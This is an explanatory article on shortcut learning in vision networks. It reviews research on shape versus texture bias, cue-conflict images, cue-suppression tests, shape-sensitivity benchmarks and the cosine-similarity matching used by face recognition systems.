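# Shortcut learning and cue reliance in vision models, including face recognition networks

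## What shortcut cues are and how reliance on them is defined

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model solves its training task using a rule its designers did not intend, and the rule breaks down when conditions change. In the standard example from vision, a neural network trained on photographs of cows in fields may label them perfectly but miss a cow on a beach, because it relied largely on the grass. In a more serious case from medicine, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped these and similar failures under one name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

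A cue is any property of an image that helps predict the right answer, such as outline, texture or colour. People name objects largely by shape, but networks can reach high accuracy on the same photographs using other cues. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly classified images by texture when texture and shape indicated different classes. Reliance on such cues is harder to judge in face recognition, because the colour and pattern of the skin may be good evidence of who someone is.

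### Rules that pass the ordinary test

Every trained network implements a decision rule that maps images to answers. Geirhos and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, sort these rules by which tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training images. Some fit the training images but fail on fresh images from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails when the images change in some systematic way, whereas the intended rule keeps working. The standard test in machine learning scores the network on a randomly chosen part of the data that was set aside before training. Because these images come from the same distribution as the training images, the test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

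Their toy example is a network that separates stars from moons. In the training images the stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, the moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Suppose a test set holds 100 stars and 100 moons and each rule runs without error. The correct answers out of 200 would be:

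| Rule | Positions as in training | Positions random | Positions swapped | Sizes random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 200 | about 100 | 0 | 200 |
| White-pixel count | 200 | 200 | 200 | about 100 |
| Shape | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained, which had three fully connected layers, learned to classify by position. It did well on the ordinary test but fell to chance when they controlled for position. Randomising position would not have exposed a network that counted pixels, because a changed test exposes only the shortcut it disturbs. A score at chance is also weaker evidence than a score below chance. A network may fall to 100 out of 200 because it relied on position or because the new pictures look unlike anything in its training, but a score near zero on swapped positions leaves little doubt that it relied on position.

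Attempts to turn this definition into mathematics have not converged, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks an agreed formal version. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer *y* that the core part lacks during training, and carries no such information in deployment:

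$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}$$

The condition does not cover the stars and moons example. Shape alone determines the label there, so position adds no information beyond shape and would not count as spurious, yet the network used position and failed. A causal definition, on which a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, covers that example but is hard to apply to other questions, such as whether a zebra's stripes cause the label "zebra". The looser behavioural definition covers all of these cases, but someone has to specify under which changes the intended rule should still work.

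### How the networks reach an answer

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters, each a grid of numbers, over the image. At every position, it multiplies each number in the grid by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. This produces a map of where a pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge with the dark side on the left. The next layer applies filters to those maps, so it responds to combinations over a wider patch. After many layers, the network condenses the maps into a list of numbers, uses it to compute a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. On the common account, which Geirhos and colleagues called the shape hypothesis in 2018, the layers build up from edges to parts such as wheels and then to whole cars. But a CNN need not work this way, because evidence summed over many small patches can also produce the right class score. The design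 does work against some shortcuts. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues say a CNN could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons, though elsewhere they write only that convolution makes location harder to use. The milder claim is safer, since some CNNs end in layers that weigh each position separately.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and handles them much as a language model handles words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the basic design. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a second list that encodes the patch's position, and puts an extra "classification token" at the front. In every layer, self-attention then updates each patch's list with a mixture of all the lists, using weights that depend on their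 contents. Opposite corners of the image can therefore interact from the first layer. The network computes the class scores from the classification token. Unlike a CNN, whose layers are built to combine neighbouring parts of the image, a vision transformer has to learn which patches are adjacent. These transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images. Because distant patches can exchange information, a vision transformer can use an object's overall outline, but it won't necessarily do so.

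A face recognition network can use either architecture but differs in its training and output. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) trains a CNN to convert a face crop of 112 × 112 pixels, aligned by five facial points, into an embedding of 512 numbers. During training, a final layer holds a reference list of 512 numbers for each person in the data; one training set has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Training turns each embedding towards the right person's reference and away from the others. ArcFace makes this task harder by adding 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between an embedding and the right reference before scoring it, which forces the images of one person into a tight cluster. After training, the engineers discard the final layer and keep the embedding, so the network can compare people who were not in its training data.

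For two photographs with embeddings *u* and *v*, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The system declares a match when the similarity reaches a chosen threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) defines the false match rate as the share of different-person pairs at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate as the share of same-person pairs below it. (*On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) uses the older names, false acceptance and false rejection.) Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so neither error rate means much alone. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation models, reports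 that the best face recognition networks miss under 1% of same-person pairs when the false match rate is 0.01%, or one different-person pair in 10,000. It also notes that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular test set, is too small to measure a rate that low because it has only 3,000 different-person pairs.

The threshold complicates any test of cues. If an alteration to the photographs lowers every similarity by the same amount, many same-person pairs will fall below the threshold and the system will fail to match them. Its embedding still separates the people, because same-person pairs still score higher than different-person pairs.

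### Shape, texture, colour and contrast polarity

Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the form of small parts and edges, such as the curve of a handle or the corner of an eye. Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish the silhouette, which is only the outer contour, from object shape, which includes the inner contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. Texture is a repeated, fine-grained pattern that stays recognisable in a small patch and whose statistical properties are much the same throughout a region. Colour refers to the colours in an image, regardless of how they are arranged. For faces, researchers often contrast shape (the geometry of the head) with surface (the colour, pigmentation and fine pattern of the skin).

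Contrast polarity describes which side of an edge is lighter. Contrast inversion reverses it everywhere by replacing each pixel value *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − *x*, as in a photographic negative. The difference between two neighbouring pixels *a* and *b* becomes (1 − *a*) − (1 − *b*) = −(*a* − *b*), so it keeps its size and changes sign. Edges and outlines stay in place, but pale skin turns dark. In a colour photograph, inverting each colour channel also turns red into cyan. To change polarity without changing hue, an experimenter can start with a greyscale image or reverse only the lightness in a colour format that stores lightness and hue separately. Both methods still change the apparent pigmentation and shading along with edge polarity.

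Shape and texture are generally entangled. A picture filled with hundreds of bottles is a texture, but each bottle in it still has an outline, and the boundary between two textures is also a contour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured how well standard image operations separate the two cues in 800 ImageNet photographs. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but spares strong edges, cut their texture measure to 52% of its original value and their shape measure to 80%. Gaussian blur removed more of both, leaving texture at 35% and shape at 66%. Shuffling square patches destroys shape but adds block edges that natural photographs don't contain. They conclude that a cue cannot be completely isolated. A result about "texture" is therefore always partly a result about the operation used to remove it.

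### Encoding, preference, reliance and competence

The statement that a network "uses shape" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the rest.

A network encodes a cue if an observer can recover that cue from the network's internal activity. The usual test freezes the network and trains a simple linear classifier, called a decoder, on the activations in one of its layers. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) applied this test to untrained networks. Their images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, with the large letter representing shape and the small one texture. Decoders trained on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early CNN, recovered either letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A network can therefore encode a cue without any training.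 Encoding still matters when interpreting other results, because experiments on a network's final answers alone can miss shape information held in its inner layers, as Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shape or Texture*.

Preference refers to which cue a network follows when cues disagree. It can be tested with cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested an AlexNet that gave the shape answer on 19.3% of such images and the texture answer on 32.1%. Its shape bias was therefore 19.3 / (19.3 + 32.1), or 37.5%, which excludes the nearly half of all answers that matched neither. Decoders recovered shape from its convolutional layers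 with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for texture. Much of the shape information was therefore present in those layers but faded in the last layers, which produce the decision. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and on clean data and found a similar division, with shallow layers contributing to shortcuts mainly by encoding the spurious cue and deep layers mainly by losing the core one.

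Reliance is how much accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue. Cue suppression measures it by weakening the cue, leaving the others as intact as possible, and recording the loss in accuracy. Burgert and colleagues argue that conflict tests cannot replace suppression, since a network may follow one cue in a conflict because it is more conspicuous in the composite image, and may still depend heavily on the other in natural photographs. They report accuracy under suppression divided by accuracy on intact images, so a drop from 95% to 76% gives 0.80. For comparisons across datasets, they also subtract chance accuracy from both figures. With 16 equally common classes, chance is 6.25% and the same drop gives 0.79; on a two-way task such as "same person or not", with chance at 50%, it gives 0.58. Redundant cues are a harder problem for the method. If texture and colour are each enough to give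 the answer, removing either one barely lowers accuracy. A small loss then shows that the network can do without the cue, but the network may still have been using it on intact images.

Competence is the ability to use a cue when no other cue is sufficient. To test this for shape, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, built pairs of images that differ only in how the same 16 square patches are arranged. One arrangement might depict a wolf and the other an elephant. A network must label both images correctly to score, and guessing among the nine categories would achieve this for about one pair in 81. Two vision transformers with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, 76.35% and 74.96%, scored 23.61% and 77.78% on the anagrams. Doshi and colleagues object to shape bias because it is a relative measure,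 which rises whether a network gets better at using shape or worse at using texture. Three known methods of raising shape bias improved performance on the anagrams little or not at all.

Success on such a test is easier to interpret than failure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between a system's underlying knowledge and its behavior on a given occasion. Native speakers stumble over long, convoluted sentences because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. Similarly, a network may misclassify black silhouettes because it cannot recognize objects by their outlines, or because silhouettes look so unlike its training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this confound in their own silhouette and edge tests and said it was why they moved to cue-conflict images.

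### A shortcut relative to what

Texture and colour can be legitimate cues. A horse and a zebra have much the same outline, so people tell them apart by the stripes. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) assembled three sets of ImageNet classes that its authors judged to depend mostly on one cue, and classified each set with separate networks for shape, texture and colour. The matching network was the most accurate on every set. On the texture classes, for instance, the texture network reached 81%, against 64% for shape and 65% for colour. The classes were chosen by intuition, so the result is partly built in, but the margins show how much legitimate evidence a rule based on shape alone would discard. Pathologists also depend on colour when they read stained tissue slides, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depend more on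 colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture, than networks for everyday photographs do.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the choice of which rule counts as intended as "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They add that the aim is not always to agree with people, since in medicine one may want a system that does better. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore requires first stating the task and the changes across which the answer should hold. For example, within one set of studio portraits, skin colour is real evidence of identity, and a face matcher that ignored it would lose useful information. But the recorded colour of one person's skin shifts across cameras, lighting and seasons, so a matcher that relies heavily on it will start rejecting pairs of images that show the same person.

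## Images that set shape against texture

The best-known evidence that networks and people use different cues comes from cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these images for their 2018 paper, and researchers still test new networks on them.

### Making and scoring the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues made the composites from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, chair and truck, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured objects were often photographs of many objects of the same kind. The researchers kept only photographs that all four tested networks classified correctly, so that an unexpected answer to a composite could not be explained by a network's failure to recognise one of the original photographs.

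They combined the photographs by style transfer, a technique devised by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge that uses a trained CNN as a measuring instrument. The program runs the object photograph through the CNN and records the activations in a deep layer, which register what patterns occur and where. It then runs the texture photograph through the same CNN and computes how strongly each pair of filters *i* and *j* in a layer responds together:

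$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Here *F<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) is the response of filter *i* at position *p*. Because the sum runs over every position, the resulting table of numbers (the Gram matrix) records which patterns occur together but not where. Finally, the program adjusts the pixels of a provisional image step by step until the image's activations resemble those of the object photograph and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture photograph. The finished picture has the layout of the object and the texture of the other photograph.

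People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain. They then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. The instructions were to choose the object they saw, and did not mention shape or texture. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

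The score leaves out 80 pictures whose shape and texture come from the same category. For the other 1,200, the formula for shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, retested ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN. Of its 1,200 answers, about 180 matched the shape and 628 the texture. Its shape bias, the share of these roughly 808 answers that matched the shape, was therefore 22.3%.

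In the original experiment, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, all CNNs trained on ImageNet. Both people and networks had trouble recognising a substantial fraction of the pictures at all. In a control experiment that Gavrikov and colleagues recount, participants told to identify the texture and ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70%. This may be because shape is hard to ignore or because the textures were hard to identify.

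### Training on repainted photographs

One explanation for the networks' behaviour is that ImageNet never requires them to use global shape. BagNets, a variant of ResNet-50, classify images using only small patches. No unit in the most restricted BagNet responds to an area larger than 9 × 9 pixels, so the network cannot relate distant parts of an object to each other. It still places the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

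Geirhos and colleagues therefore built a training set, Stylized-ImageNet, in which small patches would be much less useful. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of about 79,000. The brushwork replaces the original texture and is unrelated to the class. They used a different style transfer method from the one that produced the test images, so that a network could not benefit from having seen the same artefacts in training.

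The 9-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy on the repainted images, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. ResNet-50 scored 82.6% when trained on repainted images and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 16.4% when trained on photographs and tested on repainted images. Training on repainted images also raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Since the same architecture learned to prefer shape from different images, the preference for texture was not built into it.

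The 2018 paper also attributed practical benefits to shape, but the evidence for these is weaker. The network trained only on repainted images coped better than the standard one with almost every distortion tested except blur, but its top-one accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard network. Another network, trained on both kinds of image and then again on photographs alone, beat the standard one on ImageNet, with 76.7%. It also did better as the basis for an object detector, scoring 75.1 against 70.7 on a standard benchmark. Yet Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured this network's shape bias at 22.9%, barely above the 22.2% they found for the standard ResNet-50. Repainted images evidently helped as additional training material, but a lasting preference for shape cannot explain the gain, because the final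 round of training had removed it.

### Scores of later networks

Vision transformers usually have a higher shape bias than CNNs, and the highest scores among ordinary classifiers belong to very large ones. Training with language raises the score further in some cases. CLIP, a family of networks from OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions, and can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. A vision-language model goes a step further and connects an image network of this kind to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Gavrikov and colleagues put the conflict pictures to both kinds of system, asking the vision-language models to pick one of the 16 categories:

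| Network | Type | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN, ImageNet | 22% | 67% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, larger ImageNet | 45% | 64% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CNN, captions | 21% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Transformer, captions | 60% | 81% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 px), retrained on ImageNet | Transformer, captions then classes | 32% | 83% |
| GPT-4V | Vision-language model | 48% | 70% |
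| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Vision-language model | 64% | 82% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Vision-language model | 68% | 89% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | Vision-language model | 74% | 72% |

Training with captions does not by itself explain the higher shape scores, since the CLIP version of ResNet-50 scores no higher for shape than the ordinary one. Further training on ImageNet classes lowered the 336-pixel CLIP transformer's shape score from about 60% to 32%, which again suggests that ImageNet is a source of the preference for texture. The commercial systems in the table are now several generations old, and their successors may score differently.

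A user can also shift a vision-language model's preference by rewording the question. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image, then had a second language model search for more effective wordings, giving it the shape bias and accuracy after each attempt. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. Because the search used the test pictures, this range shows that such wordings exist but doesn't estimate what a typical user would achieve. Still, rewording could not change the answer unless the image network passed on information about both cues. The language model then selects one of them. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape class and the texture class were the two highest-ranked options for only 17.7% of pictures.

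The highest shape-bias scores came from image generators used as classifiers. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) added noise to a picture, had the generator reconstruct it once for each class name, and chose the class whose reconstruction was closest to the original. Google's Imagen reached a shape bias of 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%, compared with 92% to 99% for individual people and 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. The result looked like evidence that learning to generate images makes a network's vision more like a person's.

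Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler cause for Imagen's high shape bias. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail and with it much of the texture. They tested an ordinary CLIP-type transformer with a shape bias of 60% on blurred or shrunken pictures, without retraining it. Its shape bias rose steadily with the strength of the blur, by enough to account for Imagen's advantage. Up to a point, blur also made the network's mistakes more like people's. Its agreement with people over which pictures they got wrong rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with Imagen's 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human eye and early visual system also filter out fine detail, especially in brief glimpses, so some of the difference between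 people and networks may lie in how much detail remains when they identify a picture.

CLIP's measured shape bias can also depend on the wording it is given. Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 57% for a CLIP transformer when they averaged over 80 descriptions of each class, and 80% when they used a single description ("a bad photo of a ..."). The single description also lowered the network's average accuracy on 17 difficult tests from 71% to 55%. Gavrikov and colleagues tried other wordings on the same type of network and measured shape biases between 60% and 61%. A reported shape bias is therefore hard to interpret without the wording and the accuracy.

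Researchers still use the measure despite this. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) used it to compare networks that differ only in how much their training rewards modelling the images rather than naming their classes. Networks trained with a mixture of the two came closest to the human score. This comparison is better controlled than one between Imagen and a classifier, since architecture, size and data stay the same. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applied the original 16-category procedure to nine versions of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

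### Problems with the pictures

Style transfer does not separate shape from texture cleanly, because the patterns it copies can contain pieces of objects, such as a clock hand or a chair leg. Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy class by class on the conflict pictures and on pure shape images. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the conflict pictures seem to convey local shape better than global shape. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape images, which suggests that the texture cue contained some shape information.

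The experimenter also cannot control the strength of each cue with this method. In one picture, a keyboard covered in elephant skin is no longer recognisable, and in another, the texture of clocks hides a bear completely. If one cue is barely visible, an answer that follows the other is weak evidence of a preference.

Kim and colleagues tested how visible the cues are by asking 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of conflict pictures. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between them, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have reached the 95.9% shape figure partly because they often could not tell what the texture was. The same difficulty could explain why participants who were told to ignore shape did so poorly at it.

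The Gram matrix summarizes a CNN's own activations, and earlier work cited in the 2018 paper found that a simple classifier using only such summaries was almost as accurate on ImageNet as the full network. Style transfer therefore preserves the kind of texture information that CNNs can use, whether or not people can.

Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only the object. A CNN that adds up evidence from all positions therefore receives more evidence for the texture class, even if it gives both cues the same weight at each position. Doshi and colleagues tested this by removing the texture from the background and leaving it inside the object's outline. Scores rose substantially across their 86 networks. Standard networks gained about as much from this change as others had gained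 from training on stylised images, so part of the original texture preference was a response to the background.

The other objection is that the answer icons may have biased the human participants towards shape. The icons were silhouettes of the 16 objects, so participants may have matched outlines whenever they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues raise this possible bias but do not estimate its size. In their own experiment, they replaced the icons with written names.

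### Problems with the ratio

Shape bias is a relative measure, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2%, and another that names them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, though the first recognises a cue in only 10% of pictures. The score can also rise while a network gets worse at recognising shape, if its recognition of texture declines faster.

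Their measurements include cases that look much like this. Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead a network, so that it learns to resist such alterations. A ResNet-50 trained on strongly altered images had a shape bias of 74%, compared with 22% for the standard network, yet it was worse at recognising objects from outlines alone. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell and shape bias rose.

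They also object to the restriction to 16 categories. Suppose a network's first three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and rabbit is not on the list. The procedure then records "cat", which counts as a correct shape answer if the picture has a cat's shape. Across a range of CNNs, correct shape answers on the conflict pictures averaged 4% with all 1,000 classes available and 20% with the restricted list. Correct texture answers averaged 21% and 30%, respectively.

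This criticism matters less than the other two for comparing networks with people, because people had the same 16 options. The choice of list also changes some scores only slightly. The standard ResNet-50 has a shape bias of just under 20% with the full list and 22% with the short one, while the adversarially trained network has 90% and 74%.

### Measuring each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that puts shape and texture in separate pictures. It has 20 categories, ten that people recognise chiefly by shape (such as hourglass and clock) and ten chiefly by texture (such as strawberry and brain coral), with 300 source photographs for each. To make a shape picture, the program cuts out the object, blurs its interior to suppress the texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it takes patches of several sizes from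 inside the object, avoiding its edges, and rearranges them. People then check the results. Participants identified 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

The score uses the network's ranking of all its classes. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the position of the correct class for picture *i*, the sensitivity to a cue over *N* pictures is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

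A correct class contributes 1 if it is ranked first, 0.5 if second, and 0.01 if hundredth. Kim and colleagues report shape and texture sensitivity separately, and divide shape sensitivity by the sum of the two to calculate a preference.

On this test the standard ResNet-50 is almost evenly balanced, scoring 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. The 9-pixel BagNet scores 0.05 and 0.72, as expected, because it cannot combine distant parts of an image. The strongly adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores 0.43 and 0.50, below the standard network on both. Among versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training, those that are more accurate on ImageNet tend to be more sensitive to both cues. A ratio could not have shown this, because it can rise for one cue only by falling for the other. For example, eight networks trained on mixed or partly masked images had a slightly lower shape bias than the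 standard network on the old pictures, but a much higher shape sensitivity on the new ones, at about 0.74 to 0.85.

The benchmark has weaknesses of its own. Its shape and texture scores come from different categories, so a network that recognises hourglasses better than brain coral will appear to favour shape. The white-on-black drawings look nothing like training photographs, and a low score may reflect that unfamiliarity, the same problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to abandon outlines for conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs recognise the new pictures fairly well, with average accuracies of 46% for shape and 63% for texture. To validate the benchmark, they also tested four training methods that they expected to promote shape. All four raised the preference for shape, but none of the increases was statistically significant when they repeated the test with less distinctive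 categories. REFINED-BIAS measures competence with each cue, and its preference score is an inference from competence, so it does not establish which cue a network would follow if both were present.

### Rearranging the parts

Doshi and colleagues test global shape more directly with object anagrams, pairs of pictures that differ only in the arrangement of their patches. They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step the model made two predictions, one to make the current arrangement look more like a wolf, for example, and the other to make the rearranged patches look more like an elephant. The program put the second prediction back into the original order and combined it with the first before the next step. The final set has 72 pairs, and a network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs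 it gets right.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, or 12 pairs. The transformers DINOv2-B/14, trained on images without labels, and EVA-CLIP G/14, trained with captions, scored 61.1% and 77.8%. The best networks came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. Local detail at the seams where patches meet does not seem to be enough to succeed at the task. The seams do differ between the two arrangements, but BagNets, which are well equipped to use such detail, scored between 1% and 6%.

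An intervention inside DINOv2-B/14 supports the claim that the test depends on relating distant parts of the image. Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information in a single layer. When each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the score collapsed, most severely when the restriction was applied to a middle layer. Blocking those nearby patches and leaving the distant ones available made little difference.

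Across the 86 networks, the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, which Doshi and colleagues corrected for accuracy, so each measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Some of the divergence comes from methods, such as training on stylised images, that raise shape bias but barely improve performance on the anagrams. Maps of the pixels that influenced the stylised ResNet-50 often highlighted small, richly textured fragments. The Configural Shape Score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. It had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, against 0.62 for shape bias, and 0.76 with reliance on the object rather than the background, against 0.32.

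Those correlations come from networks that also differ in size and training data, so they do not establish that sensitivity to arrangement causes the other benefits. The pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, a style that probably appears more often in the captioned web images used to train some of the networks than in ImageNet. This difference could explain part of ResNet-50's poor result.

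A comparison of its internal activations makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. In ResNet-50's final layers, activations were more alike for two pictures made of the same patches than for two pictures of the same animal made of different patches. By the final layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, activations were more alike for the two pictures of the same animal, and sharing patches no longer made activations for different animals more alike.

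### What survives of the 2018 finding

The difference between standard CNNs and people on these pictures is not in dispute, but its size is much less certain. The textured background pushes CNNs toward texture, while the hard-to-name textures, and possibly the icons, push people toward shape. The finding also does not hold for networks in general, since changing the training data was enough to make ResNet-50 favor shape.

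The broader claim that such CNNs depend more on local patterns than on the arrangement of parts has held up better, since the BagNet and anagram results support it without using the conflict pictures. But local patterns include local shape, and style transfer copies many fragments of local shape along with the texture. Using ordinary photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away but lost far more accuracy when they disrupted local shape.

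## Images with one cue removed

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline, fur and colouring all indicate that the animal is a cat. In cue suppression, researchers weaken one of these cues and measure how much accuracy the model retains, but some of the loss may come from other damage to the picture.

### Operations that weaken shape, texture or colour

Burgert and colleagues weaken shape cues by cutting a photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. Textures such as fur stay recognizable within each square, but the outlines no longer join up. They use a 3 × 3 grid to test reliance on global shape. In a picture 224 pixels wide, its squares are about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold a dog's head, so shuffling them mainly destroys the overall arrangement. They use a 6 × 6 grid to test reliance on local shape. Its squares are about 37 pixels wide, so it cuts through the head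 as well, but shuffling them also destroys the overall arrangement.

A bilateral filter weakens texture. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of similar colour, so it hardly mixes pixels across a strong edge. Converting an image to greyscale removes colour.

Burgert and colleagues used pixel-level measures to check the operations that remove shape or texture. They measured texture by the amount of fine detail and shape by how closely the edges matched those in the original picture. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of image patches left the texture measure unchanged and cut the shape measure to 18% of its original value. The bilateral filter separates the two cues less cleanly.

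### People and networks on the same 800 photographs

For their main experiment, Burgert and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence. They prepared five versions of each photograph: intact, coarsely shuffled, finely shuffled, smoothed and grey. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph, so that nobody could recognise a shuffled image from having seen it intact. The picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. Participants then clicked one of 16 category names or a button marked "not clear".

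The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the intact ones, which was between 85% and 97% for everyone listed:

| Observer | Coarse shuffle (global shape) | Fine shuffle (local shape) | Smoothing (texture) | Greyscale (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
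| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after the fine shuffle. A network that classified mainly by texture should show the reverse, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact. People also found the fine shuffle hardest, but they kept 76% of their accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such CNNs rely chiefly on local shape, and that this was mistaken for a preference for texture in the original conflict experiment.

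The coarse shuffle reduced people's accuracy by less than 4%. People may normally use global shape and still do well on this test, because a square 75 pixels wide often contains a recognisable part, such as a wheel or a face, that is enough to choose among 16 categories.

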